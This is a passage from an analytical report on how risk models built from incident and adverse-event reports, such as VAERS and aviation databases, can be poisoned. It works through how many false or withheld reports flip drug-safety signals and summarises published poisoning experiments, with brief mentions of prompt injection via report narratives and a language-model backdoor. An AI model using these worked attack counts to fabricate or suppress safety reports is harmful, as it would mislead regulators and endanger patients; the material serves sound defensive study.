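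An insider's motive could be money, loyalty to a former employer, political conviction or a wish to clear a backlog. They can lower a product's risk score by coding a death as "outcome unknown" or by merging two separate accidents as duplicates. They can also raise a rival product's score by choosing the more serious of two plausible codes or by leaving real duplicates in. Coders have legitimate discretion, so one wrong choice is weak evidence of deliberate distortion. If the written narrative has been kept, a second reader can at least compare it with the code.

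A dishonest labeller can do more damage when fewer people check each label. In the hospital study by Tabaie and colleagues, described earlier, one person working alone assigned nearly all the labels. A dishonest person in that position could have shaped almost everything the model learned. Relying on one labeller is common in research and is not a sign that anything went wrong. An official system that retrains on corrections from its own staff could have the same weakness if nobody reviews the corrections.

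There seems to be no public evidence of coders secretly falsifying labels to influence a risk score, but people have openly disputed how officials interpret reports. Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool* describes a memo in which Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine centre, reportedly blamed the COVID-19 vaccine for the deaths of at least 10 children without citing evidence. The deaths had been reported to VAERS, and FDA staff had already reviewed them. More than a dozen former FDA commissioners objected that Prasad's proposals for stricter regulation relied on a reinterpretation of selective evidence.

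This dispute about causation shows how much can depend on the people who interpret reports, though it isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the data. If officials reclassify ten deaths and a later model uses their classifications as labels, the model's output will change even though every narrative stays the same.

Officials can also change codes for ordinary reasons. In May 2026, the FDA announced that it would stop supporting certain country and adverse event codes in electronic reports on medical devices, as part of the move to AEMS. Morgan Lewis warns more generally that the FDA's new methods of turning submissions into database entries may affect the database's contents. If a model is trained on reports from before and after such a change, its output could wrongly reflect a change in the products. An insider might also use the change to hide a few deliberately false codes.

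### People who compromise a data feed

Reports often pass through several systems before they reach a model. A hospital may use a vendor's reporting software, an airline may export records from its safety system, and AEMS uses AI tools to redact and digitise reports. Someone who breaks into one of these systems could alter or delete reports from many organisations at once, including the severity ratings those organisations assigned.

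A criminal might alter incident data for extortion, a company to hurt a competitor, and a state to discredit another country's regulator or aircraft industry. The attacker could raise or lower risk scores. For example, by breaking into a reporting-software vendor, a device maker's accomplice could delete reports of the maker's device failures at hundreds of hospitals, or copy reports of a rival's failures into the records of hospitals where they never occurred.

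The attacker may still lack important knowledge and control over the data. A feed of raw narratives doesn't reveal the labels that analysts add later, and a model may draw on other sources that contradict the compromised one. But an attacker who can't create new records may still be able to change the features of existing ones. With the exploit predictor studied by Suciu and colleagues, an attacker could do this by tweeting about a software flaw.

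If a safety body retrains its model in batches, an attacker may need to control the feed for only one or two of them, as long as the altered records concern a product with few other reports. But breaking into a feed takes skill and carries serious legal risk, and a company that wants to look safer can more easily withhold its own reports. There seems to be no well-documented case of someone breaking into an incident-data feed to change a risk score.

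None of the cases here is known to have been an attack on a learned model. Cruise wanted to influence investigators, Laidler wanted to test VAERS, and Britain's railway workers were responding to pressure from employers and clients. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a risk model through incident reports. This is only weakly reassuring, because a successfully withheld report leaves no trace in the database. A company can also distort a model without knowing that it exists, by hiding reports for reasons that predate such models.

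### VAERS and the planned AI tool

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC and the FDA, has been working on a language-model tool for VAERS since December 2023. *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, an entry in HHS's 2024 inventory of AI projects, described a tool that would let FDA reviewers query the database and receive customised results. The 2025 inventory described a more ambitious generative AI tool that would find patterns across VAERS reports and generate hypotheses about the negative effects of vaccines, according to a February 2026 Wired story republished by Mother Jones. HHS had not deployed the tool by then.

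HHS does not appear to have announced a deployment since, and the tool may well still be in development. The 2025 inventory is the latest that HHS lists, and *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein, 2026) does not include the tool among the vaccine-injury measures it describes.

It is also unclear whether false reports could poison the tool in the strict sense of corrupting its training data. The 2024 entry lists VAERS reports as agency data for training, fine-tuning or evaluating the model, without specifying which. If HHS trains the model on them, false reports could affect what it learns. If the model only reads them when a reviewer asks a question, they can't affect its training, but a batch of false reports could still create a pattern that leads it to a false hypothesis. An attacker could also put instructions to the model in a report's narrative,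 a method that is known to work against language models that read untrusted text.

Specialists disagree less about using AI on VAERS than about what should happen afterwards. Leslie Lenert, a former CDC official, told Wired that government scientists had used older language-processing methods on VAERS for years, so a move to newer models was unsurprising. VAERS has provided useful warnings before, including one about a rare clotting disorder after the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. Jesse Goodman, a professor of medicine at Georgetown University, thought language models could detect unknown safety problems but expected many false alerts. He worried that CDC, after deep staffing cuts, might not have enough skilled people to check the leads.

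The flow of reports may soon change too. On October 8, 2026, HHS (2026) announced measures that it said would improve how the government identifies and investigates health problems. They include a proposal to pay physicians for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS and a requirement that electronic health records capture adverse events after vaccination. HHS is also updating VAERS so that people can file reports from a phone.

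In the CIDRAP article, Scott welcomes easier reporting but argues that paying doctors for reports and opening a clinic for people who report vaccine injuries would collect claims about causes without verifying them. Recorded injuries would then rise even if actual injuries did not. This would be stimulated reporting rather than poisoning, since a doctor can be paid for honestly reporting a suspicion. But an expected rise would also make a campaign of false reports easier to hide.

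In the 2024 inventory, HHS classified the tool as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting. That was defensible for a tool that helps reviewers search a database, but is much less so for one that suggests which vaccines may be causing harm.

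## How many false reports it takes to change a ranking: a worked example

For most risk models, it takes an experiment to find out how many false reports an attack would need. But simple drug-safety scores are formulas, so an analyst can calculate the number exactly. The simplest widely used score is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), a measure of disproportionality. The database and products in this example are invented.

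### The score and the signal rule

The database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 mention a particular event, E. Product A has 500 reports, and 5 of them mention E.

| | Reports with E | Reports without E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | a = 5 | b = 495 | 500 |
| All other products | c = 995 | d = 98,505 | 99,500 |

The PRR is the share of a product's reports that mention the event, divided by the same share for all other products:

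PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

E appears in 1 percent of the reports on product A and 1 percent of the reports on all other products, so the PRR for A is 1.0.

Each report goes into only one cell of the table, even if it names several medicines or events, according to the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on the use of statistical signal detection methods* (2006). But each product-event pair has its own table, so one false report that lists five events can raise five scores.

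Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed a rule for deciding when a score deserves attention. A pair counts as a signal if it has at least 3 reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table is from what one would expect if the product and the event were unrelated. With Yates's correction, a small reduction that makes the test more cautious, the formula is:

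χ² = N(|ad − bc| − N/2)² ÷ [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

where N is the total number of reports. The rule is still among the most frequently used, according to Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*.

A signal in this sense is only a reason to read the reports. When Evans and colleagues applied the rule to 15 newly marketed drugs in the UK, it produced 481 signals. Of these, 70 percent were known side effects, 13 percent were probably due to the patient's disease, and 17 percent needed further evaluation.

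### Raising a false alarm

Suppose someone files false reports of E with product A to make A look dangerous. After five of them, the PRR is 1.98 and chi-squared is 3.92, both just below the rule's thresholds. With the sixth, A has 11 reports of E out of 506. The PRR rises to 2.17 and chi-squared to 5.84, and A has a signal. Those six reports make up 0.006 percent of the database.

The number of false reports needed depends little on the exact rule. Five would satisfy the alternative rule in the European agency's draft, which requires at least three reports and a 95 percent confidence interval for the PRR whose lower end is at least 1. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* says the agency now uses the reporting odds ratio, a close relative of the PRR, and five are enough with that measure too. *Data Mining in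 Drug Safety* found published PRR thresholds of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. At 1.5, three false reports would be enough, unless the rule also required a chi-squared of 4, which would again take six. An attacker who didn't know which rule was in use could file ten and satisfy all of them.

False reports don't have to be detailed or convincing, because disproportionality analysis gives every report the same weight. Fusaroli and colleagues use montelukast, an asthma medicine, to show how this ignores the strength of the evidence. In 2009 the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the World Health Organization's database, identified sensitivity to light as a possible side effect based on 16 reports from eight countries. In two of them, the reaction came back when the patient took the medicine again, which is good evidence of a causal link. Yet the database still shows no disproportionality for this pair,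 with 31 reports against an expected 37. A one-line fabrication would change the score as much as either report of the reaction coming back.

A batch of reports from a common source has probably created a strong signal at least once. The cancer drug docetaxel has 886 reports of anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, where 101 would be expected. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95 percent of them list the same seven complaints, a combination that almost never occurs elsewhere in the database. Fusaroli and colleagues think a single court case plausibly produced them. Without the reports that list all seven, 67 remain where 97 would be expected, and the signal disappears. The patients may well have been truthful, but the formula counted their reports as hundreds of independent observations.

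A regulator who reads the six false reports about product A may recognise that they are false, but outsiders often can't check. Cutroneo and colleagues note that the narratives in the FDA's older drug database were not public, so a researcher who found the signal there would have had only the coded fields. *The Rising Misuse of Pharmacovigilance Reporting Systems* (2025) warns that public dashboards have already led to many weak studies that present thousands of statistical associations as "safety signals", and that these studies can affect what clinicians and patients do. Six false reports could therefore do some harm even if no regulator believed them.

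### Hiding a real signal

Product B also has 500 reports, but 15 of them mention E. Its PRR is 3.03, and the signal is real. To hide the signal, an attacker has to bring the PRR below 2.

| Method | Reports needed | B's PRR afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add harmless reports about B | 258 | Just under 2 |
| Add reports of E with other products | 516 | Just under 2 |
| Withhold B's reports of E | 6 | 1.84 |
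| Recode E as something else in B's reports | 6 | 1.82 |

Hiding B's signal by adding harmless reports takes 43 times as many reports as creating a false signal for A, because each harmless report about B adds one to a total of 500, while each false report of E with A adds one to a count of 5. Deliberate masking, which adds reports of E with other products, is even less efficient because it has to raise the rate of E across the whole database.

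Both methods are also conspicuous. The first increases the number of reports about B by half, and the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) suggests monitoring products for such increases. The second increases the total number of reports of E by half. The attacker would also have to spread those 516 reports over many products, because a handful about any product with few reports would trigger a new signal for that product.

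In this example, a manufacturer or a coder can lower a score by withholding reports with as little effort as an outsider needs to raise one by filing false reports. Removing five of B's 15 reports leaves the PRR at 2.04, and removing a sixth takes it below 2.

The manufacturer may not control enough of the reports, because doctors and patients can also report directly to the regulator. Suppose only four of the 15 go through the manufacturer. Withholding those four lowers the PRR to 2.24, which is still a signal. But the manufacturer would then need to add only 60 harmless reports to remove the signal, instead of 258, and 60 extra reports are much easier to explain.

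### A score with shrinkage

Statisticians know that ratios based on a few reports are unreliable, and some scores correct for this by shrinkage, which pulls a score towards "nothing unusual" when there is little data behind it. The best known is probably the information component (IC), which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

The expected count works as in the venlafaxine example earlier, so for product A it is 1 percent of 500, or 5. An IC of 0 means that there are as many reports as expected, and before shrinkage an IC of 1 would mean twice as many. A pair usually counts as a signal if the lower end of the IC's 95 percent interval is above 0. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* uses this approximation for the lower end:

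lower bound = IC − 3.3 / (observed + 0.5)^0.5 − 2 / (observed + 0.5)^1.5

Product A starts with 5 reports observed and 5 expected, so its IC is 0 and its lower bound is −1.56. Five false reports raise the lower bound to −0.16, and a sixth raises it to +0.02, so the attacker needs six reports, as with the PRR. The documentation for *ic_tail* (2025), part of the vigicaen software package, describes a more exact calculation based on the gamma distribution. It gives −0.12 after five false reports and +0.06 after six, so the attacker still needs six.

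Shrinkage doesn't help because the added 0.5 is meant only to keep one or two reports from creating a signal, as *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression* explains for a related score on drug interactions. The lower bound allows for chance, but the six reports are coordinated. Fusaroli and colleagues point out that such intervals account only for random variation, not for systematic bias.

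With the IC, an attacker could hide product B's signal by withholding five reports or by adding about 300 harmless ones, an even wider gap than before. A stricter rule would make false alarms harder to create. If the lower bound had to exceed 1 instead of 0, the attack on product A would take 14 reports instead of six, but the rule would also miss some real hazards.

### What decides the number

For the PRR threshold of 2, the number of false reports an attacker needs is

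(2pn − a) / (1 − 2p), rounded up

where n is the number of reports about the product, a is how many of them mention the event, and p is the share of all other products' reports that mention it. For product A, this is (10 − 5) / 0.98, or 5.1, which rounds up to 6. If the event is uncommon and the product starts with a PRR of 1, the answer is roughly the number of genuine reports of the event that the product already has. The attacker only has to double it. (For very small products, the requirements of three reports and a chi-squared of 4 matter more than the PRR.)

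This table uses the same database and event for products of different sizes, with the approximate formula for the IC.

| Reports about the product | Of which mention E | False reports needed, PRR rule | False reports needed, IC rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 500 (product A) | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 52 | 18 |

Small products are the easiest to attack under either rule, but for the largest product the IC rule is much easier to trigger than the PRR rule. After 18 false reports, there are 68 reports of E against an expected 51, which is only a third more than expected but too many to put down to chance. The European Medicines Agency has a good reason to accept such small excesses. Its 2017 guidance reports that a lower bound worked better alone than with an extra threshold on the ratio, and warns that a higher threshold could miss side effects that increase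 a risk only modestly. This sensitivity also helps an attacker who wants to discredit a popular medicine.

An attacker also needs fewer false reports when the event is rare. If only 100 reports in the database mentioned the event and none of them concerned product A, three false reports would satisfy the PRR rule. If 10,000 reports mentioned it, including 50 about A, the attacker would need 63 false reports.

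The size of the database hardly affects how many false reports the attacker needs. If it grows to a million reports, 10,000 of which mention E, and 5 of product A's 500 reports still mention E, the attacker still needs six, although their share of the data is a tenth of what it was. This supports the claim by Abtahi and colleagues that the absolute number of poisoned records matters more than their share. However, the number needed grows with the number of genuine reports about the same product and event.

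Dividing the data into subgroups reduces the number of false reports needed to create a signal. The agency's guidance says that separate analyses by age group or region find more real side effects in large databases, with fewer false leads. But if product A's reports fall evenly into five age groups, each group has 100 reports about A and one that mentions E, and three false reports are enough to create a signal in one of them. *Disproportionality Analysis for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection in Small Databases or Subsets* (2020) recommends at least 500 reports for a national database and 5,000 for other subsets. The study used shuffled real data to see how many signals appeared by chance. That is a sensible guard against noise, but it doesn't test what happens when someone chooses where the extra reports go.

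An analyst can run this sensitivity test on any real table by adding, removing or recoding one report at a time until the signal appears or disappears. Medical researchers do something similar with clinical studies. *The Robustness Index* describes the unit fragility index, which keeps the totals of a two-by-two table fixed and changes the cells by one until a result gains or loses statistical significance. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery* reports that, across 18 reviews of individual specialties, the median number of changed outcomes needed to make a significant result insignificant was three. A low number for a drug signal is therefore not evidence of tampering, but an analyst can use it to find signals that depend on so few reports that someone should read every one.

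### Measuring the damage to a ranking

A safety body that ranks products by PRR needs to know what false reports do to the order, and there are several ways to measure it. The most direct is the change in rank, which is how many places an item moves. Another is the overlap of the top k, meaning the share of the k highest-ranked items that stay among them, where k is best set to the number of items the body has time to investigate. Rank correlation summarises the whole list in one number. Kendall's tau, introduced earlier, is one version. Another is Spearman's rho, which for a list of n items without ties is

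rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose a regulator ranks 20 products by their PRR for event E and investigates the top three. Someone then files the six false reports about product A.

| Product | Reports of E, out of 500 | PRR before | Rank before | PRR after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 15 | 3.03 | 1 | 3.01 | 1 |
| C | 13 | 2.62 | 2 | 2.61 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 2.01 | 3 | 1.998 | 4 |
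| F | 9 | 1.81 | 4 | 1.80 | 5 |
| G | 8 | 1.60 | 5 | 1.60 | 6 |
| H | 7 | 1.40 | 6 | 1.39 | 7 |
| J | 6 | 1.20 | 7 | 1.19 | 8 |
| A | 5, then 11 out of 506 | 1.00 | 8 | 2.17 | 3 |
| Twelve others | Various | Below 1 | 9 to 20 | Below 1 | 9 to 20 |

Product A jumps five places and five others each drop one. The squared changes add up to 30, so rho is 1 − 180/7,980, or about 0.98, and tau is about 0.95. Both values suggest that the ranking has barely changed, as tau did in the earlier example with 1,000 products. But only two of the original top three are still there, because A has taken D's place.

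Product D also loses its signal, although nobody has touched its reports. The six false reports slightly raise the rate of E among products other than D, which lowers D's PRR from 2.01 to 1.998, just below the fixed threshold of 2.

An attacker can also exploit a PRR ranking by targeting a product with few reports. Three false reports of E about the product with 20 reports and none of E would raise its PRR to 13.0 and put it at the top of the list, far above B. Shrinkage does help here, because the product's IC lower bound would be only 0.19, behind B at 0.62 and C at about 0.36. *Autoimmune Reporting Signals in FAERS Reports Listing COVID-19 Vaccines as Suspect Products* takes a similar precaution. Its tables list events by reporting odds ratio, but the authors say that the order does not show how strong the evidence is, and they treat any estimate based on fewer than five reports of the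 event as having limited support.

Correlation can even be higher after the worse attack. If B's manufacturer withholds six reports of E, B loses its signal but stays in the top three. If it withholds seven, B's PRR falls to 1.64 and B drops from first place to fourth, so the regulator no longer investigates the most dangerous product on the list. Rho is then 0.99, higher than after the false alarm about A.

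## What experiments on learned risk predictors found

Unlike simple drug-safety scores, learned risk models combine dozens or thousands of features in ways that depend on their training records, so the practical way to find out what changes their predictions is to attack them. Nobody seems to have published such an attack on a model trained on aviation, medical or workplace incident reports, although anyone could train and attack one using the public ASRS or FDA data. The nearest medical example may be an older study, cited by Suciu and colleagues, in which fake patient records changed a model's predictions for a whole group of patients. The closest direct evidence comes from experiments that Suciu and colleagues published in 2018 on two models that score security risks.

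### Attacks on a breach predictor and an exploit predictor

One of these models, a random forest like Siow's aviation classifier, predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. Its data cover 2,292 organisations, 382 of which had a recorded breach, and include 74 features for each, such as its size, its misconfigured servers and the history of its internet addresses on blacklists of malicious activity. Suciu and colleagues rebuilt the model from the original data, trained it on half the organisations and chose their targets from the other half.

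The imagined attacker plans to hack a particular organisation and expects the intrusion to put the victim's addresses on blacklists, which would raise its predicted risk. To prevent that, the attacker leaves the victim's record unchanged and gives similar blacklist histories to organisations with no known breach. The attacker could do this by hacking their servers and sending spam from them, or by tampering with a blacklist directly. The labels for those organisations still show no reported breach, so a model trained on the altered data learns that such a history is fairly harmless and rates the victim as low-risk.

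The attack altered 18 records on average, about 1.6 percent of the training set, and succeeded in 34 percent of 2,002 attempts. The poisoned model kept 98 percent of its performance on other organisations. Every target had suffered a breach that the unpoisoned model correctly predicted, so each successful attack hid a real risk.

The 34 percent is an average of two very different results. Suciu and colleagues simulated one attacker who had compromised a single blacklist and another who had broken into a few organisations and could change their standing on every blacklist. One attacker succeeded 5 percent of the time and the other 63 percent. The less successful attacker could change only a limited number of the features based on blacklist history, and was presumably the one with a single blacklist, which would feed only some of those features. Both attackers faced the same model and the same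 kind of target, so the difference in their control over the features seems to account for nearly all of the gap.

The exploit predictor estimates whether someone will produce an exploit, or working attack, for a known software flaw. Its data cover 4,140 flaws, 268 of them with a public exploit, and its 72 features come from Twitter and public vulnerability databases. The attacker has written a new exploit and doesn't want potential victims to get an early warning. The attacker finds similar flaws that nobody has exploited and posts tweets about them, using the words people use about the target flaw. The model should gradually learn that those words don't predict an exploit.

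The attack altered seven records on average and succeeded in only 6 percent of 1,932 attempts. The attacker couldn't change the genuine information in the vulnerability databases, which kept the poisoned records from resembling the target closely enough. If the data held few flaws similar to the target, the attack reached its limit of 20 altered records without changing the prediction.

| Model attacked by Suciu and colleagues | Type of model | Poisoned records, on average | Attacks that succeeded | Performance kept |
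|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Neural network | 16 | 70% | 97% |
| Android malware detector | Linear | 77 | 50% | 99% |
| Data-breach predictor | Random forest | 18 | 34% | 98% |
| Exploit predictor | Linear | 7 | 6% | 100% |

A risk model that scores products from incident reports alone probably resembles the more exposed version of the breach predictor, because anyone who can influence the reports can influence most of the model's features. A model that also uses sales figures, inspection results or maintenance records is more like the exploit predictor. Suciu and colleagues suggest that developers take features from uncorrelated sources so that no single attacker can manipulate many of them.

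A record in these experiments is an organisation or a software flaw, not a single submission, so the record counts may understate how many false submissions an attack would need. Altering one flaw's record could take many tweets from many accounts. If a risk model has one row for each infusion pump, with counts and averages taken from hundreds of reports, changing one row could take dozens of false reports. If each report is its own row, as in Siow's and Tang's models, a single false report is enough to poison one record.

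### When the attacker knows less

The attackers in the table knew everything about the model they attacked, so Suciu and colleagues describe these results as upper bounds. The bounds apply only to this method of attack, and someone may have found a better method since 2018.

They also tested weaker attackers on the malware detector. An attacker who knew only a fifth of the detector's features had to test attacks on a substitute model built from those features. The attacks worked 79 percent of the time on the substitute but only 3 percent of the time on the real detector. Knowing three fifths of the features raised the real success rate only to 12 percent, although the attacker still expected 77 percent. Hiding the training records protected the detector much less than hiding its features. An attacker who had only a tenth of the records still succeeded 27 percent of the time, about half the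 rate of an attacker who had them all.

That supports publishing reports but keeping some features secret. But secrecy wouldn't keep false reports out of the database. An attacker who wrongly believes a campaign worked has still filed the reports, which may distort something else.

Another experiment tested whether poisoned records get the labels the attacker wants. To poison the malware detector, the attacker makes harmless apps that share some features with a malicious one and hopes that antivirus engines will label them harmless. Suciu and colleagues built thousands of such apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines. Among apps made from originals that the service still considered harmless, 89 percent got the harmless label. Someone who files a false incident report similarly depends on an analyst to assign the severity they want. This result suggests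 that getting it may be easy if the report looks ordinary, though human analysts may be harder or easier to fool than antivirus software.

The image classifier didn't follow the pattern for leverage. Attackers who could change only a quarter or half of each picture did about as well as those who could change all of it, and those who could change three quarters did somewhat better. Suciu and colleagues think smaller changes made the poisoned pictures blend in better. So limiting what an attacker can change seems to be a good defence for models built on separate, named features, like those in coded incident records, but it may not work for neural networks that learn their own features from raw data.

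### One mislabelled copy

The attackers above had to work around labels they didn't control. In experiments run in October and November 2026, Alparslan tested a simple attack by someone who does control the labels. The attacker makes an exact copy of a target record, gives the copy the wrong label and adds it to the labelled records that the model uses.

The experiments mainly tested two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN. Developers train these models in advance, mostly on synthetic tables. To predict a new record's label, the model reads the record alongside a table of labelled records, called the context, without further training. Anyone who can write to that table can therefore affect the next prediction.

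Alparslan used 30 public datasets with binary labels and only numerical features. The context held at most 2,400 records, and the poisoned copy replaced a randomly chosen one. There were 1,480 target records, and Alparslan counted only those that a model had classified correctly before the attack. For comparison, Alparslan trained three ordinary models on the same poisoned tables.

| Model | How it uses the labelled records | Correct predictions flipped by one mislabelled copy |
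|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Many decision trees, each built on a random sample of the records, vote | 98.7% |
| TabPFN | The records vote on the new one, with more weight for those the model finds relevant | 65% |
| TabICL | The model places the new record among the labelled ones in an internal space and classifies it by its position | 53% |
| CatBoost | Decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors so far | 52% |
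| Logistic regression | One weight for each feature, fitted to all records at once | 1.8% |

Three copies flipped 94 percent of TabICL's correct predictions and 97 percent of TabPFN's. The models' ranking of the other test records barely changed, by no more than 0.001 on average on a standard measure, so an operator who monitored only overall performance would not have noticed the attack.

To check that the wrong label was responsible, Alparslan repeated the experiments with correctly labelled copies. Across all the models and datasets, these flipped only one correct prediction. They also corrected about four in five of the tabular foundation models' mistakes. The sensitivity that makes these models easy to mislead about a single item also makes them easy to correct, which may be useful to a safety body that receives a well-founded report about a case its model has misjudged.

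Among the records whose predictions flipped, TabPFN gave the true label an average of 23 percent of the vote after one poisoned copy and 4 percent after three. In a risk ranking, an item with a score that low would fall far below the cutoff, so an analyst who also checked the items just below it would probably still miss it.

Results varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. One copy flipped every correct prediction on an ozone dataset and none on a pulsar dataset. On mammography data, it flipped 20 percent of correct predictions for TabICL and 29 percent for TabPFN. CatBoost was vulnerable on different datasets from the other two, so a safety body could hardly estimate its own exposure from someone else's results, even for the same type of model.

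### Why local models are more exposed

A local model bases each prediction mainly on the training records that most resemble the case at hand. This often makes it accurate, since past runway excursions in heavy rain are a better guide to another such excursion than bird strikes are. It also means that a single record that closely resembles the case can outweigh thousands of others.

The random forest shows this most clearly. In the usual design, each tree trains on n records drawn at random, with replacement, from the full set of n. The chance that a given record misses a tree's sample is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37 percent for large n, so the poisoned copy gets into about 63 percent of the trees. By default, most software lets each tree keep splitting the data until every final group contains only one label. The target has the same features as the copy, so in those trees it ends up in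 the copy's group and receives the copy's wrong label. About 63 percent of the trees therefore vote for the wrong label, which is a majority.

This argument suggests two ways the attack could fail. If the developer requires every final group to contain at least, for example, 20 records, the poisoned copy is only one of the 20 or more records that determine its group's prediction. If the data already contain a genuine record that is identical to the target and has the true label, no split can separate that record from the poisoned copy. Alparslan didn't test the first possibility, but notes that more strongly regularised models, whose settings limit how closely they fit the data, might flip less often.

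The second appears in the results for the tabular foundation models. Seventeen target records had an exact genuine duplicate, and a single poisoned copy flipped none of them in either model. Even five poisoned copies flipped only targets with three or fewer genuine duplicates. One mammography record had 708 duplicates, and five copies barely affected it. This resembles the result for the drug-safety formulas, where the attacker has to at least match the number of genuine reports of the same thing. Coded incident records may often have exact duplicates, because many different events reduce to the same handful of codes. Duplicates would then give common types of event a good deal of protection but unusual ones almost none.

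Logistic regression is at the other extreme. It learns one weight for each feature, and every record in the table affects every weight, so one record among 2,400 can hardly change any of them. But it was the least accurate of the five models before the attack. On the measure used for the other test records, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.885, against about 0.96 for the tabular foundation models. A safety body that chose it purely for its resistance to this attack would be accepting more errors in everyday use, even when no one had poisoned the data.

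When a TabPFN prediction flipped, the single poisoned copy received 31 percent of the vote on average, which isn't enough to win by itself. The genuine records with the wrong label also gained weight, to a combined 45 percent, about four times what they had before, and Alparslan compares the copy to a catalyst. An investigator looking for the cause of a wrong score might therefore find that genuine records carried most of the vote.

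A comparison with untargeted attacks shows that the position of wrong labels matters more than their number. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked earlier or related models by flipping the labels of the most central records, those closest on average to all the others. Accuracy fell by only 2.8 to 3.7 percentage points across 24 datasets. When they inserted wrong labels at the centre of a class, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. An attacker would need to do far more to seriously degrade such a model than to cause a single wrong answer.

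### How realistic the access is

Alparslan's attacker has to know the target's features before the model processes it, write to the data and choose the label. In incident reporting, some of these requirements are harder to meet than others.

Overwriting an existing record is probably the least important of the three conditions. Alparslan replaced records instead of adding new ones so that the table stayed the same size, and one extra record among 2,400 would presumably have much the same effect. So an attacker who can only submit new reports may be nearly as dangerous, provided the other two conditions hold.

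An organisation that reports on itself can easily know the target in advance, whereas an outsider can't predict the details of someone else's next accident. For example, an airline with a few days left to report a serious event could first file a few invented events with the same aircraft type, flight phase and weather, all rated minor, and then file the real one. If the authority's model uses past reports directly as input, as a tabular foundation model would, the false reports would take effect immediately. If the authority retrains a model every few months, the airline would have to wait for the next retraining, and the old model would probably give the real report its first score.

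Controlling the label is usually the hardest part of an attack. In Alparslan's experiments, one altered record flipped the random forest almost every time. Attacks on the breach predictor, which used the same random forest design, succeeded only 34 percent of the time, even with 18 altered records. The data and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but an obvious difference is that the breach attacker could neither copy the target exactly nor label anything. The 34 percent figure is probably the better guide where an agency assigns the severity after reading the narrative, as with Siow's data, but Alparslan's figures become more relevant where the reporter rates the severity and nobody checks it.

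An exact copy is the easiest kind of poisoned record to find, and Alparslan says the study wasn't looking for an attack that would get past a check. A real attacker would change a few details. How much the effect weakens as the copy becomes less exact is unknown, and for incident reports this may be the most useful question to answer next.

### Scores that are numbers

These experiments all use models that choose between two or more labels, but many risk models produce a number, such as an expected loss or a severity from 0 to 100. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) is the standard early study of poisoning for such models. It covers linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted features. One of its three datasets is medical, and the model uses a patient's demographic details, genes and other medicines to predict the right dose of warfarin,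 a drug that prevents blood clots but is dangerous in the wrong amount.

The attacker adds invented patients to the training data and chooses both their features and their doses. An algorithm starts with extreme values and adjusts each invented patient step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error, retraining the model as it goes. When invented patients made up 20 percent of the training data, the predicted dose changed by an average of 139 percent for half of the real patients and by about 359 percent for one in ten. When they made up 8 percent, the predicted dose changed by 75 percent for half of the real patients.

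These numbers are alarming, but the attack aimed to make the model as wrong as possible for everyone, and a model that suddenly doubled most patients' doses would not stay in use for long. It also needs many more records than the attacks above. The experiment drew on 1,400 records, about a third of which seem to have been used for training, so 8 percent would be roughly 40 invented patients among 470 real ones. Few people who file incident reports could supply 8 percent of the records used to train a national model, although a large manufacturer might supply far more than that for its own type of device.

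Jagielski and colleagues also designed the invented patients, houses or loans using a substitute dataset instead of the real training data. In most cases, these did about as much damage to the real model as those designed with the real data, although the attacker still knew the features and the type of model. Together with the malware results, this suggests that an attacker needs to know the features but not the actual training records.

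Linear regression proved much easier to poison than logistic regression, a close relative, because the attackers added different kinds of records. Alparslan's poisoned record is a copy of an ordinary one with a label that is either right or wrong, which limits how far it can shift the weights. Jagielski's attacker adds many records with extreme values that all shift the weights in the same direction. A model that resists a single well-placed record can still fail when an attacker adds many.

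### Reports in free text

Most incident reports contain a narrative, and the results for tables are weak evidence of how poisoning would affect a language model that reads the narratives directly. The best-known result for language models, the backdoor planted with 250 documents, doesn't settle this either, because it relied on a trigger that honest text almost never contains.

An attacker who wanted a language model to underrate the danger of faded runway markings would need enough false reports to outweigh the honest reports of that danger. Nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring how many that would take.

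The route Alparslan tested may be more relevant to how safety bodies use language models. A tool can rate a new report without training on past ones, by retrieving the most similar past reports and giving them to the model as examples. Alparslan points out that retrieval would be sure to select an exact copy of the target, since nothing is more similar to it. The model would then see the copy alongside a handful of genuine records instead of 2,400, although these would be the genuine records most similar to the target and so the best able to counteract the copy. Alparslan raises this possibility for tables and does not test it, but the same reasoning should apply to narratives.

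### Raising an exploit score with invented activity

The experiments so far used researchers' own copies of models. In December 2024, a data scientist at the security company Morphisec tried to change the output of a live model, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). EPSS estimates how likely it is that someone will exploit a given software flaw in the next 30 days. It publishes free daily scores for every listed flaw, and security teams around the world use them to decide what to patch first.

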